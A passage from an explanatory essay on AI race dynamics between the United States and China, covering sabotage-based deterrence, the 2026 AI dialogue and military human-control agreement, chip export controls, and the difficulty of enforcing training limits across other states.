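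All these agreements need the rival's consent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect countries to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI, first with espionage and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, with attacks on data centres. Since the United States and China could each sabotage the other, neither could count on winning a race. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

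In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of sabotage can make racing worse than holding back. Suppose a country gets 3 if both hold back and 4 if it alone races, but nothing if its rival sabotages the project. Racing alone is worth less than 3 on average if sabotage has more than a 25 percent chance of succeeding. As with Gan's inspections, sabotage doesn't have to be reliable to deter racing.

The threat of sabotage has to be believable, though. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a major AI programme, and bombing a data centre could start a nuclear war. A saboteur also needs to know when a rival has gone too far. This is difficult to judge from outside, and a leader that is slowing down to make its AI safe may look much like one that is hiding its progress. Gan cites a warning by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that new technology can make deterrence temporary.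 For example, a country could move its research into secret or well-defended sites, which would also make a later treaty harder to verify.

Sabotage probably works better as a last resort to back up a treaty than as a replacement for one. Katzke and Futerman think that once leaders understand the danger of a race, the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement. Inspections would reduce the chance of an attack based on a false alarm.

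### What the two governments have done

For most of 2026, American policy was closer to the case for racing. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a government-funded programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues point out that his government had repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which seems inconsistent with racing. They also see none of the secrecy on either side that surrounded the development of nuclear weapons.

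China's public statements put more weight on control. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity with President Xi Jinping's remark that AI must develop under human control. But such statements are easy to make and don't show how Chinese companies or the army would behave if they took the lead.

The two governments discussed AI at several meetings in the autumn of 2026, including talks between negotiators on the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September. A report by the state news agency Xinhua, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the wider economic talks candid, in-depth and constructive. After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents, but Beijing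 did not immediately comment. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious and what each side would have to tell the other.

The dialogue had started by November 11, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. It is unclear whether the incident channel works yet.

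Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI carry out major military actions by itself. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

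On November 20 Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. He explained the decision by saying of superintelligence that "it may be too super". If he meant it, the remark could matter more than the channel, because the two countries are in an assurance game only if their leaders believe in the danger.

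#### Cheap promises first

So far the two governments have chosen subjects on which safety requires little sacrifice. Neither wants a machine to start a war, so they give up little by keeping people involved in decisions to use weapons. This is still mutual restraint, and it is difficult to verify because an inspector can't tell from looking at a weapon whether a person will have to approve its use.

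The incident channel is more like agreeing on which side of the road to drive on, because it works if both countries use it in the same way, and neither falls behind by answering a call. It could also support a later treaty. Gan assumes that every discovery of cheating is genuine, but real inspectors will sometimes be wrong. Governments that can quickly ask each other about a finding are less likely to restart a race by mistake.

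None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent considered the military agreement unrelated to the competition between the two countries. He called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is the best-shot argument for staying ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

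Chip controls are compatible with an agreement in Gan's model, because a slower follower gives the leader more time to respond to cheating. But China may take the controls as evidence that the United States intends to win, which in an assurance game is a reason to race. Their effect probably depends on whether the United States offers to relax them in return for restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation could become possible once a model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology. Such cooperation again requires both governments to take those risks seriously.

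### Other states

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers, but it would depend on other countries from the start. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists what governments would have to do to limit the training of powerful models. They would need to know where existing chips are, where new ones go and what large data centres do with them, and they would have to restrict some research.

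New chips are the easiest to track, because a handful of factories make almost all the advanced ones. Many of these factories are in Taiwan, whose status China disputes. Only a few countries supply the essential machines and memory chips. Any of these countries could make a treaty much easier to enforce by reporting its sales, or undermine it by selling to a country outside the treaty.

Existing chips are harder to track. Smugglers leave no records, governments may stockpile chips before a limit takes effect, and armies may refuse to let inspectors into their data centres. Trump said in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he enforces this, inspectors will have fewer foreign sites to check, though other countries may respond by building their own.

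A country outside the agreement could also catch up while the United States and China pause. Suppose a third country is two years behind and has 1 percent of the leader's computing power. If that power doubles every six months and the country learns nothing from anybody else, Gan's formula implies that it would catch up after about 37 months. It would then be ahead by the end of a five-year pause. Strict control of chip sales could prevent this by slowing the growth of the third country's computing power.

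Controlling chips also becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to train a given system falls by two-thirds each year, which is at the low end of the estimates Barnett cites. At the high end, it falls 60-fold each year, so a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 28 chips two years from now.

A finished model is even harder to contain. Training one may take 10,000 chips or more, but only a few are needed to run it, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before anyone trains a model dangerous enough to need containing. Until then, a treaty needs to include only the countries able to train such a model, but afterwards it would need to include every country where somebody might have a copy.
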